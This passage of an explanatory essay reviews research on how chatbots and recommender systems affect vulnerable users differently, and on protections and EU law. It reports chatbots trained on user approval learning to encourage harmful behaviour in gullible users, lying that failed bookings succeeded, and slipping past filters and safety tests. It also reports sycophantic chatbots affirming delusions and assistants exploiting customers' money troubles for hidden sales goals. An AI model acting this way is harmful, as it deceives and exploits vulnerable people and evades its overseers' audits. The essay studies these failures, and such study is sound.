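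The more widely repeated finding is that people who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it, even compared with people who had started with similar scores. Socialising fell and dependence rose most clearly in the heaviest-using tenths of participants. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes, so this is a correlation, and all three explanations remain possible.

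Adjusting for starting scores weakens the second explanation but doesn't rule it out. The adjustment accounts for people who were lonely before the trial, but not for someone whose relationship ended in the second week and who then talked to ChatGPT every night. Participants who were lonelier at the start also had more emotional conversations during the month, which is direct evidence that loneliness affects how people use a chatbot.

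No group went without a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using one at all made people lonelier. Average loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

### Emotional use among a few

Phang and colleagues also examined ordinary ChatGPT accounts. They followed people who, on at least one day, had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of its Advanced Voice Mode, a feature for spoken conversation. Automated classifiers searched the transcripts for signs such as loneliness, dependence or affectionate language, and no person read them. The analysis covered about 6,000 users who mostly spoke English.

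The typical heavy user showed most of these signs in fewer than 1 per cent of conversations, if at all. They were common only in the top tenth of users, a small number of whom showed them in more than half of their conversations. Phang and colleagues ranked users separately for each sign, so the top tenth for loneliness and the top tenth for affection may not be the same people. The classifiers are also more likely to flag a long conversation, because one message showing a sign is enough to flag the whole conversation.

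Hours of use are a poor marker of emotional use. Heavy users showed more of it than a random sample of voice-feature users, but a platform that treated all heavy users as emotionally attached would be wrong about most of them. Many people spend hours with a chatbot for work, study or language practice.

Among heavy users with at least 14 days of data, emotional use stayed level or fell for most and rose for a few. If long use steadily drew people into emotional attachment, one would expect increases to be more common. The researchers had no information about events in users' lives, so they could not tell whether the chatbot caused the increases.

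Even a small share of users can be a large number of people. ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users in early 2025, so if one in a thousand came to depend on it emotionally, that would be 400,000 people. A trial with 981 participants would include about one such person on average, which is too few to learn anything about the rest.

### Two weeks without AI

Taking a chatbot away from people who already use it is a better test of the first explanation. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked the main services and checked whether people had used ChatGPT on other devices. Most participants used ChatGPT for practical tasks, not for company.

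Loneliness in the two-week group fell by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the one-day group (p = 0.03). People in the two-week group also had more in-person contact with others, and some described asking family or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. Among the 442 people who answered a survey two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16. The trial found no significant effect on mood or broader well-being.

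Because people were randomly assigned to stop, this supports the first explanation. Using AI made these people slightly lonelier than they would have been after two weeks without it. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval from about −0.19 to −0.01. A larger share of the one-day group dropped out (26 per cent, compared with 14 per cent of the two-week group), which could bias the comparison, but correcting for dropout gave similar results.

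The trial found no sign that heavy users benefited more. The effect on loneliness was almost the same however much time people had reported spending on AI each day (p = 0.97). This is surprising if more time on AI does more harm, because someone who gives up three hours a day cuts their exposure far more than someone who gives up 20 minutes.

Hours of use could still matter despite this result. Its p-value implies that for each standard deviation of extra daily use, the effect could have been up to about 0.09 larger or smaller, which is nearly as big as the average effect. People's estimates of their own use are also unreliable, and the trial excluded anyone who used ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day, which made the lightest and heaviest users more alike.

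People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer became less lonely when they stopped using it (p = 0.02). Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes more embedded in people's routines over the years. Early adopters may also differ from later ones in other ways, such as working from home more often. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that hours per day are the best measure of exposure, since an account's age may reflect how many habits have formed around using ChatGPT.

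Only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week could take part, so the most attached users probably stayed away. The trial therefore provides the weakest evidence about the people a marker of heavy use is supposed to identify. Effects also seemed to vary among participants. When Zhao and colleagues asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed, about 42 per cent described an improvement, another 42 per cent little or no change, and 9 per cent a mixed or worse experience. These self-reported before-and-after comparisons don't measure the effect on each individual.

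A trial like this might be easier to run with teenagers than one that gives them a chatbot, because it removes a possible harm instead of adding one. It would still need their parents' permission and a large sample.

### Nineteen people with delusions

Some researchers start with people who have already come to harm. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose families did. Many came through a support group. The logs contained 391,562 messages, or more than 20,000 per person on average. One user believed that the AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

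Moore and colleagues used a language model to label every message for 28 features and checked a sample of 560 by hand. More than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, meaning flattering or too agreeable, and 21 per cent misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. When users mentioned violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

These logs show that such conversations happen and how, in detail, a chatbot can go along with a delusion, which is useful to anyone trying to make chatbots safer. They can't show how common delusions are among users, because the researchers looked for people who had been harmed and left out logs with no sign of delusion. They also can't show that heavy use is dangerous, because even if all 19 people chatted for hours a day, a million people who never had a delusion could have done the same.

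The 80 per cent figure has the same limitation. Without logs from other users, nobody can tell whether these chatbots were unusually sycophantic or behaved this way with everyone. If they behaved this way with everyone, the difference must come from the users, their circumstances or the amount of exposure.

The three explanations of heavy use also apply within conversations. Messages expressing romantic interest tended to come before much longer exchanges, and Moore and colleagues note that such messages could either promote intense use or result from it. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes Moore as saying that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" these spirals. The logs support the claim that chatbots encouraged the users' beliefs, but nobody observed whether the same people would have developed delusions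 without a chatbot. Logs from equally heavy users who stayed well would at least show how their conversations differed. Records of both groups' mental health from before they started chatting would help to separate the chatbot's influence from existing problems.

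## AI systems that treat susceptible users differently

The chatbots in Moore and colleagues' logs may have treated vulnerable users differently. A system that adapts to its users can affect equally susceptible people unequally, for instance by encouraging one gambler to keep betting and urging another to stop. The effects are more unequal if the most susceptible people also get the worst treatment.

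### Training on users' approval

Some companies train chatbots partly on what users like. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a program that predicts whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot will react to a reply with "Love". Training used this prediction as one of three scores, alongside helpfulness and safety. The Love score sometimes penalised replies that rightly refused a request.

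Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when users' approval is the main thing a chatbot learns from. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training, and repeated these steps until its ratings stopped rising:

1. The model holds 160 short conversations with simulated users.
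2. A second language model plays each user and rates the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations become examples to imitate, and the lowest-rated sixteenth become examples to avoid.

In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist for people tempted by things such as drinking, theft or gambling. When every user rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it within a few rounds. A pharmacist with a lottery habit wondered about selling medicine from work to pay for tickets, and the chatbot called the plan clever and explained how to avoid being noticed. In another setting, a booking tool always failed, and the chatbot learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded.

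Most people would not reward a therapy chatbot that encouraged harmful behaviour, so Williams and colleagues divided the users into two kinds. "Gameable" users rated such encouragement highly, and the others preferred sound advice. The chatbot could read a note on each user's background. The notes described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while behaving normally with everyone else.

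The experiment with simulated gamblers shows how a system can come to expose a few people to worse content than others see. However, a gameable user is not quite the same as a susceptible one. The gamblers already wanted to gamble, and the experiment did not measure whether the chatbot changed anyone's preferences.

### Why the training objective favours this

Suppose gameable users rate encouragement 8 and sound advice 5, and the others rate encouragement 3 and sound advice 7.

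| What the chatbot does | Gameable users (2%) | Other users (98%) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 8 | 3 | 3.10 |
| Gives everyone sound advice | 5 | 7 | 6.96 |
| Encourages only gameable users | 8 | 7 | 7.02 |

Targeting scores only 0.06 points higher, but the score includes no penalty for it. The low ratings from the other 98 per cent of users train the chatbot to encourage harmful behaviour selectively rather than to stop.

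Selecting examples can also magnify a small group's influence. About three of the 160 conversations in a round would involve gameable users. If those users rate encouragement higher than anyone rates good advice, their conversations can make up three of the ten examples to imitate.

The cue doesn't have to describe a user's vulnerability. In a follow-up test, the background notes differed only in that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to target gameable users even faster. In another test, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart from what they said next. It gave harmful replies in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with others.

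In these follow-up tests, however, half the users were gameable, which makes targeting much easier. With the ratings in the table, encouragement raises the expected rating only if the chance that a user is gameable exceeds 57 per cent. If half of users are gameable, a cue slightly more common among them is enough to pass that threshold, but if 2 per cent are, the cue has to be about 65 times as common among them as among other users. A note that calls someone gullible is a strong enough cue, but a single hint from a real user rarely would be. A chatbot that remembers months of conversation could combine many hints.

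### Remedies that partly failed

Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training. In the therapy setting, the examples hardly reduced the harm, even when they made up three quarters of the data. But the models did better on standard safety tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

They then had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations it classified as harmful before the chatbot learned from them. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried worked best in every setting. In the therapy setting, the chatbot still learned some harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filtering model had let through. In the booking setting, it stopped lying about failed bookings but began talking users out of booking, for instance by mentioning bad weather at the destination, a subtler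 tactic that the filtering model often missed.

### How far the result carries over

The experiment shows that targeting can emerge but does not measure how often it does. The users were simulated, the model was small even for 2024, and the researchers designed the feedback to be exploitable. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some details were unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails. They found similar harm in models more than three times as large, but did not repeat the test with 2 per cent gameable users on those models.

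Some evidence suggests that real users reward replies that may be bad for them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. About one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. In 0.076 per cent, the chatbot's replies had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, value judgments or actions.

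Such conversations were also more common when users were more vulnerable, which makes it hard to dismiss the premise of Williams and colleagues' experiment that what users approve of sometimes differs from what benefits them. The pattern doesn't show that Claude had learned to target anyone, because people in a crisis may ask for reassurance more often.

Whether larger models are safer depends on the setting. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of the settings and trained 11 models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Half the simulated users were gameable. In the therapy setting, the gap between how harmfully models treated gameable users and other users tended to be smaller in larger models (rank correlation −0.84). The gap tended to be wider in larger models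 when users asked a general chatbot for advice (0.81) or talked about politics (0.72).

In the therapy setting, the instructions explicitly described the chatbot's role and the user's vulnerability. In the other two settings, the model had to infer what users wanted from how they wrote. When Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting to resemble the therapy one, the correlation with model size moved close to that in the therapy setting. Larger models therefore seem better both at heeding explicit warnings and at exploiting subtle hints.

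Safety training protected some models. Two models without it treated gameable users much worse in the therapy setting, while safety-trained models of the same size showed little or no such difference. The training method may also have helped, because it compared several replies to the same message and so could reinforce only behaviour the model already produced occasionally. Williams and colleagues' method picked the extremes from a large pool, which gives a rare harmful reply more chance of becoming common.

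### A sales goal the customer can't see

A system can also target people without learning from their feedback if the company that deploys it gives it a goal. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline customer who is very short of money and asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a sales goal, the assistant recommends the refund every time. With a hidden instruction to promote the voucher, it cites the customer's tight budget as a reason to take the voucher.

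The study covers 15 models and 540 everyday decisions, each with two options. The researchers first recorded which option a model preferred and then told it to promote the other. They also wrote customer messages in pairs that differed by one sentence, so that one customer disclosed a vulnerability and a matched customer said the opposite. A reply counted as exploitative if it used the disclosed situation as a reason to take the promoted option, decide at once or stop asking others. The measure of targeting was:

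targeting effect = rise in exploitative replies to the vulnerable customer − rise in exploitative replies to the matched customer

Both rises are differences between replies with and without the sales goal. The table gives the results for the nine open models when the instruction simply stated the goal.

| Vulnerable customer | Matched customer | Targeting effect |
|---|---|---|
| Very anxious | Calm | +6.7 points |
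| Very short of money | Money is no issue | +10.4 points |
| Doesn't understand the subject | Knows it in some detail | −3.4 points |
| Has nobody to talk to | Has family and friends | No clear effect |

The result for knowledge is negative because an assistant can also exploit the matched sentence, for instance by flattering someone who claims to know the subject. When the models were also instructed to hide the goal and sound neutral, the effect for money stayed at about 10 points, but the effect for anxiety disappeared.

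Twelve of the 15 models targeted customers who disclosed distress or money trouble. GPT-5.4-mini did the opposite with customers who disclosed money trouble, with an effect of −6.7 points. It advised one such customer not to buy the seat selection it was supposed to sell. GPT-6.1-sol promoted the hidden goal in at most 2.1 per cent of replies, so developers can evidently build assistants that don't do this.

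Because the messages differ by only one sentence, this is strong evidence that the disclosure itself changes the reply. But Jiang and colleagues used invented customers who sent a single message, and did not test whether real customers would follow the advice. Someone short of money may be harder to talk out of a refund than someone better off.

### When vulnerable users get less agreement

Treating susceptible users differently can also protect them. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied about 47,000 turns of conversation with Replika, Character.AI and GPT-4.1. They sorted users' messages by the kind of vulnerability expressed and chatbots' replies by type, then estimated how likely each chatbot was to give each type of reply. They used questionnaires on depression, anxiety and loneliness to identify higher-risk users.

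When users expressed inner distress, Replika was 13 percentage points less likely to agree with the beliefs of higher-risk users than with those of other users, and 26 points more likely to ask them a follow-up question. Less agreement may well protect someone whose beliefs about themselves are distorted. But GPT-4.1 was 27 points less likely to ask higher-risk users a follow-up question when they were upset about outside events.

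These differences are tentative. The Replika data came from only 47 conversations, and none of the differences by psychological risk passed the study's strictest statistical test. Higher-risk users may also have said different things within the same broad category, so a chatbot that responds only to the content of each message would appear to treat them differently.

Even a clear difference in how a system treats users may have little effect on them. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to discuss relationships for five days with a chatbot that remembered earlier talks, one that had a profile of them, or one that knew nothing about them. The 992 participants in the analysis clearly noticed the personalisation, but it made no detectable difference to how close they felt to the chatbot, how much they said they disclosed, or how many of its impossible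 suggestions they accepted. These are averages, and nobody had trained the chatbots to exploit anyone, so the result doesn't contradict Williams and colleagues. It is a good reason to measure a system's effects on people as well as its behaviour.

### What a recommender has yet to learn

A recommender can affect users unequally because it has less information about some of them than others. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a 2022 experiment on a Chinese short-video platform. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted the ranking of videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent in the treated group, and some of the increase lasted for weeks. The researchers' explanation is that people's reactions to the videos gave the recommender new information about their tastes, which it used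 to choose more appealing videos.

They expected the celebrity share of the feed to change most for users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. For users who had already seen a lot, one more video would barely change the recommender's estimate of their interest. For users who had seen almost none, the recommender probably already predicted low interest with high certainty. For users in between, it had some evidence of interest, but its estimate was still uncertain.

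| Earlier celebrity content in feed | Relative change in celebrity share |
|---|---|
| Most | −0.05% |
| Second fifth | +1.13% |
| Middle fifth | +1.71% |
| Fourth fifth | +0.62% |
| Least | +0.62% |

The pattern fits the prediction, and on this account the differences come from what the system had yet to learn about users, not from how easily they were influenced. But the evidence is weak. None of the four lower fifths differed significantly from the top fifth, and the largest changes amount to about one more celebrity video every nine days for a user who sees 400 videos a day. The prediction also fits poorly with the rest of the theory, in which a recommender learns little about whether a user would like something it rarely shows. By that reasoning, the system might have had the most to learn about the bottom fifth.

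A platform that sees one group's feeds or viewing change more than another's could easily conclude that the first group is more suggestible. To check, it would have to show both groups the same videos and stop the recommender from adapting.

### The odds that an audit misses it

Suppose an auditor reads a random sample of n conversations to look for harmful treatment. The chance that the sample contains none of the affected conversations is:

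chance of missing them all = (1 − share affected)ⁿ

| Share of conversations affected | Missed by a sample of 50 | Missed by a sample of 100 | Sample needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 36% | 13% | 149 |
| 0.076% | 96% | 93% | About 3,940 |

The second row uses Sharma and colleagues' estimate of the rate of severe reality distortion. Both rows assume that the auditor recognises every affected conversation. If the auditor overlooks one in five, the chance of finding none in a sample of 100 rises from 13 to 20 per cent at the 2 per cent rate.

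Finding an affected conversation is also easier than recognizing the pattern. A sample of 149 conversations would contain about three affected ones on average, and an auditor might mistake them for occasional errors unless they checked what those users had in common.

A random sample of users may include some who are affected, but testers who write their own messages will miss the problem if those messages never show the relevant cues, however many they send. Standard tests had this weakness in Williams and colleagues' experiment. The model that targeted 2 per cent of users scored the same for flattery and toxicity as before training.

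Paired messages like those in the sales study are more efficient because every pair includes the cue. But they work only for cues the auditor thinks of, and few would think of a favourite colour. Tests that use single messages would also miss a model that recognises its targets only after a second message. If the targeting came from training, the cues must appear in the conversations the model was trained on. The company that trained the model can search those conversations, but outside auditors usually can't see them.

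## Protecting the people who are most easily influenced

A company that can search its records for users whom its chatbot exploits could also search for easily influenced users in order to protect them. It might show them less gambling content, give them a more cautious chatbot or alert a relative. The argument for such targeted protection has four premises:

1. Some people are much more susceptible than others.
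2. The platform can identify them.
3. Being identified doesn't itself harm them.
4. The protection works.

Evidence for very large differences in susceptibility is patchy. Persuasion trials found mostly modest differences between large groups, but they could easily have missed highly susceptible people, who would be rare if they exist.

### Screening a million users

Suppose 2 per cent of a platform's million users are susceptible, and the platform has a test that identifies 80 per cent of them and correctly clears 90 per cent of everyone else.

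| | Susceptible | Not susceptible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16,000 | 98,000 | 114,000 |
| Cleared | 4,000 | 882,000 | 886,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 14 per cent of the flagged users are susceptible, because the test flags four fifths of the small group who are susceptible and a tenth of the much larger group who are not. It also misses 4,000 susceptible users. A flagged user is still about 31 times as likely to be susceptible as a cleared one. For half of the flagged users to be susceptible, the test would have to clear 98.4 per cent of the users who are not susceptible.

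The platform could test the flagged users again. If the second test were equally accurate and its errors were unrelated to the first one's, 22,600 people would remain flagged and 57 per cent of them would be susceptible, but the number of susceptible people missed would rise to 7,200. In practice, a second test based on the same usage records would repeat many of the first one's mistakes. The list would also go out of date if susceptibility changes within months, as the studies of adolescents suggest.

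About 14 per cent of flagged users are susceptible, and whether that is good enough depends on what the platform does to them. Let B be the benefit of protection to a susceptible user and C the burden it places on anyone else. Protecting the flagged users does more good than harm if 16,000 × B exceeds 98,000 × C, so B must be more than about 6 times C. Extending the protection to the cleared users helps another 4,000 people but burdens 882,000, which is worthwhile only if B is more than about 220 times C. A reminder to take a break is such a small burden that the platform might as well show it to everybody. Cutting people off from a chatbot they use for work might do more harm than good even if only flagged users are cut off.

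This calculation adds up benefits and harms across different people, which not everyone accepts. Someone who thinks no number of small annoyances can outweigh a ruined life would apply protections more widely.

### What a list can do to the people on it

A manipulator could profit from the same list even if the test is too inaccurate to justify restricting the people on it. Suppose a fraudster pays $1 to approach each person and collects $10 from each susceptible one. Approaching all million users would bring in $200,000 and cost $1 million. Approaching only the flagged users would bring in $160,000 and cost $114,000, for a profit of $46,000. The 98,000 false alarms, the test's main drawback for a protector, would cost the fraudster only $1 each.

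The manipulator could be a thief, a business that buys the data, or the platform itself. If engineers give a recommender the susceptibility score as an input and train it to maximise viewing time, it may learn to show flagged users whatever keeps them watching. A chatbot can learn whom to target without a score, as happened with the simulated gamblers, but having one would make this easier. The platform can reduce the danger by deleting the score and keeping only a setting, such as "no gambling content". But if only flagged users have that setting, it still identifies them.

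People may also feel humiliated to learn that a company has classed them as gullible. If the flag depends on what people say in conversation, those who find out may stop mentioning their worries, and the people in most trouble would have the strongest reason to keep quiet. All of this also affects the 98,000 people whom the test wrongly flagged.

### Hiding the data hides the subgroup

Strict privacy rules would prevent such lists by stopping the platform from keeping individual records. But the system then couldn't tell users apart, so it couldn't treat a minority differently even when it should.

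Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback*, give an example with two equally common types of user and two categories of content. The recommender is given how much each type likes each category, but not which type a user belongs to. Users leave the first time they dislike something.

| Category recommended every time | Chance that type 1 likes each item | Chance that type 2 likes each item | Average likes, type 1 | Average likes, type 2 | Average likes, everyone |
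|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.95 | 0.10 | 19.0 | 0.11 | 9.55 |
| Second | 0.79 | 0.81 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 4.01 |

Recommending the first category every time gives the best average, but nine in ten type 2 visitors leave after one item. If the recommender could tell the types apart, it could give each its favourite category, and the overall average would rise to 11.6. All of that gain would go to type 2 visitors, who get very little of the benefit they could have when the recommender can't identify them.

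The designers in this example know that the second type exists, which they might have missed if they had only totals. The heavy users in the earlier recommender trial were identified only because the platform recorded hours of use. One compromise is to measure susceptibility only among volunteers in a trial, publish group results, and use them to set rules for everybody. Nobody outside the trial then needs a score. However, the volunteers may not include the most vulnerable people.

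### Whether the protection works

Simulations show that protection can work if the platform already knows who needs it. *First, do no harm* (2026) describes RankAid, a recommender that ranks risky items lower and items with therapeutic value higher as a user becomes more vulnerable. Each adjustment has its own setting. At the peak of a simulated crisis, the user saw no harmful content, and nearly all recommendations were therapeutic. Accuracy fell slightly.

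The simulation supplies the vulnerability score, which nobody knows how to measure well. With the screening test above, 98,000 people who were not in danger would also get a feed full of therapeutic content. Some might find it upsetting, or worry about what the platform has inferred about them.

Protection that helps a group on average can still harm some of its members. In the earlier trial, heavy users kept their preferences less often on the new recommender, so a cautious platform would return them all to the old one. By Kallus's bounds, this could cause up to 10 per cent of heavy users to drop a preference they would have kept on the new recommender. The lower bound is zero, as it always is when each group gets the option with the better average outcome, so the trial can't show whether the policy harms anyone.

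Targeted protection may also weaken protection for people the test misses, such as the 4,000 susceptible people whom the screening test cleared, because a company that believes it has found the vulnerable users has a reason to relax the rules for everyone else. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI's age prediction system followed an announcement that adults would get access to some previously restricted content.

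Another objection is that adults have a right to be influenced. A person who changes her mind easily may enjoy trying new things, and may be right to trust advice. Overriding her choices because of a statistical score is paternalistic even when the score is correct. The objection is weaker for children, for someone in an acute crisis, and for someone who asked for help in advance, as Alice did when she told her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food.

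### The same limits for everyone

Limits that apply to everyone don't require a list of susceptible people, stigmatise nobody, and cover people a test would miss. However, they also restrict everyone who doesn't need them. Limiting exposure may also fail to protect the most susceptible people, such as Tom, who reacted strongly to only a few recommendations.

Other limits restrict what the feed contains. Borgs et al. require each user's chance of seeing a category of content to be at least γ times the average chance across all users. If γ is 0, personalisation is unrestricted, and if γ is 1, everyone gets the same mix. Suppose true crime makes up 10 per cent of the average feed. With γ at 0.5, the other categories must fill at least 45 per cent of Mira's feed, half their average share, so true crime can fill at most 55 per cent. The rule would prevent the most one-sided feeds without anyone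 having to judge who is suggestible. But applied mechanically, it would also require the platform to show a recovering gambler at least half the average amount of gambling content.

A platform could instead penalise harmful content directly. In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, Chee, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2024) look for policies that balance clicks against harm when recommendations also change users' interests. Accounting for these changes matters because a recommendation that does little damage today may make a user more likely to choose harmful content later. But if the policy weighs average clicks against average harm, a small gain for many users can still outweigh large harm to a few.

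### Controls that users choose

A "not interested" button avoids paternalism because users decide for themselves what they want less of, but most users hardly use it. De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, studied a month of data from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. Only about 29 per cent of users gave negative feedback on any video. Among those who did, 60 per cent flagged fewer than one video in 1,000, and 96 per cent fewer than one in 100. About 8 per cent of the users who flagged videos later saw one they had already flagged.

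People also watched flagged videos for about the same fraction of their length as other videos, so viewing time is a poor substitute for asking people what they want.

De Toni and colleagues propose a filter with an adjustable limit on the share of unwanted videos, called α. The system scores each video and drops those below a threshold, replacing them with videos the user has already watched and not flagged. It sets the threshold using data from n users whose feedback it already has:

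n/(n + 1) × average share unwanted + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 users and a limit of 5 per cent, the average share in those data must be at most about 4.9 per cent. The small margin allows for chance, and the method guarantees that the expected share for a new user drawn from the same population is at most 5 per cent.

The guarantee applies to the average across users. It would hold even if 2 per cent of users saw only unwanted videos, as long as the other 98 per cent averaged about 3 per cent. It also covers only videos that people flag. Someone whom a feed has converted to a conspiracy theory won't flag videos about it, so this kind of control is least useful to the people who change most. Making a choice in advance, with a delay before they could undo it, would protect them better, but they would have to foresee the problem.

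### Limits on how far each user may shift

A platform could address unequal susceptibility directly by measuring each user's preferences regularly and intervening whenever they move too far, but the screening problem arises here again.

Suppose the same million users have their preferences scored on a scale, and that ordinary change and measurement error together have a standard deviation of 10 points among people the recommender doesn't affect. A limit of 20 points in either direction would stop 4.6 per cent of these unaffected people, or about 45,000. If the recommender moves the 20,000 susceptible users by an extra 15 points, the limit would stop about 6,200 of them, so roughly one in eight of the people stopped would be susceptible. More frequent measurement would reduce the error but not the ordinary change, and some of the largest shifts would be welcome, such as a new enthusiasm for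 the violin.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) describes a way to remove a recommender's incentive to influence users without measuring individual users. During training, the system is rewarded for recommending what users like, but not for results it achieves by changing what they like. In a simulation where people become more interested in whatever topics they see, this slowed the drift in their preferences and added less than 15 per cent to training time. A recommender without an incentive to change people's preferences can still change them by accident, and the preferences of highly susceptible users would still change more than those of others.

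### Training for the worst-off users

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, where a loss is a number that is higher when the system does worse for a user. An alternative is to minimise the average loss among the worst-off share of users. Statisticians call this quantity the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. Consider two recommenders, each with ten users:

| | Loss for nine users | Loss for the tenth user | Average for all ten | Average for the worst-off two |
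|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender A | 1 each | 20 | 2.9 | 10.5 |
| Recommender B | 3 each | 5 | 3.2 | 4.0 |

Ordinary training selects A, although one of the ten users does very badly under it. Training on the worst-off fifth selects B, which is slightly worse for the other nine.

To optimise this without sorting all the users, Togashi, Oka and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Collaborative Filtering*, start from a standard formula:

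CVaR = smallest value, over all ξ, of ξ + (1/α) × average of max(0, loss − ξ)

Here α is the share of users counted as worst off, and ξ is a threshold. For recommender A, with α at 0.2, the best threshold is 1. The excess over it is 19 for one user and 0 for the rest, an average of 1.9. The formula therefore gives 1 + 1.9/0.2, or 10.5, as in the table. Training alternates between estimating the threshold and refitting the recommender with more weight on users above it. Togashi and colleagues smooth the formula so the method can run on a very large platform.

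They aimed to keep dissatisfied users from leaving, not to limit influence. Singh et al. (2020), in *Building Healthy Recommendation Sequences for Everyone*, come closer to addressing the problem of susceptible users. According to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), their method uses CVaR to train a recommender to maximise positive feedback while limiting users' cumulative exposure to health risks. CVaR matters here because a limit on average exposure could be met even if a few people received one unhealthy recommendation after another.

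The choice of loss also matters because it determines which users count as worst-off. Bob, who came to love conspiracy theories, gives the system excellent ratings. If the loss were based on ratings, he would be among the best-off users, and training for the worst-off would not help him. A loss based on exposure to risky content would at least reflect what he sees, though someone must decide which content is risky.

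No version of this approach needs a test for susceptibility, which is its great advantage over targeted protection. *Improving Minimax Group Fairness in Sequential Recommendation*, by Acharya, Wardrope and colleagues, compares several methods for groups that ordinary training serves badly, such as people with unusual tastes. Group DRO concentrates on the worst-served group, so it needs data on who belongs to which group, while CVaR needs only each user's loss. *Fair DRL* (2025) falls between the two. It is a training method, tested on treatment for high blood pressure, that penalises differences between vulnerable and resilient patients and sorts people by their predicted risk if these groups are unknown. Outcomes became more equal across demographic groups with little loss of overall performance. However, platforms have no measure of influence comparable to a doctor's measurement of blood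 pressure.

Protecting the most easily influenced people can leave other users worse off. In a simulated advertising system, *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) found that training with a limit on bad outcomes improved the worst cases but lowered the average reward.

The worst-off users may not be the ones the recommender harms most. Someone who is lonely after a bereavement may have a high loss whatever the recommender does. If the tenth user's loss were 20 with either recommender, the average for the worst-off tenth would also be 20 with either, and the objective would not depend on the other nine people's losses. Training on the worst-affected users would require knowing the recommender's effect on each person, which nobody can observe.

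### The average consumer and the exception

The same choice between the average person and the unusual one arises in European consumer law. Under Directive 2005/29/EC on unfair commercial practices, the usual question is whether a practice would distort the decisions of an "average consumer", who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". According to the preamble, this is not a statistical test, so courts judge for themselves how a typical consumer would react.

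Article 5(3) makes an exception for practices that are likely to distort the economic behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group that is particularly vulnerable because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity. If the trader could reasonably be expected to foresee this, a court judges the practice by its effect on the average member of that group, which in statistical terms is a conditional average effect rather than an overall one.

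The exception fits toy advertisements aimed at children better than it fits recommender systems. Credulous people count as vulnerable, but if they are spread thinly across every age and income, they may not be clearly identifiable. A platform that builds a test for susceptibility could make them identifiable, and it would then find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. This gives companies a slightly perverse incentive not to build such a test.

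Personalisation may shrink the relevant group to one person. The European Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive suggests that a court could judge a highly personalised practice from the perspective of the person who received it. The guidance isn't binding, but its reasoning fits a chatbot that says something different to every customer.

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, protects individuals as well as groups. It bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if the system materially distorts that person's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The distortion can be either the objective or the effect, so if a chatbot learns in training to target vulnerable people, the company can't defend itself by saying it never told the chatbot to do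 so.

The ban is also narrower because its list of vulnerabilities doesn't include credulity. If an assistant exploits a poor customer's money troubles, that customer would have a stronger case than a well-off adult who is easily persuaded. Article 5(1)(a) may help the well-off adult, since it covers manipulative and deceptive techniques whoever the target is, but it also requires significant harm. Under either provision, someone has to show that the system distorted the person's behaviour, although nobody can observe what the person would have done without it.

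### Rules by age

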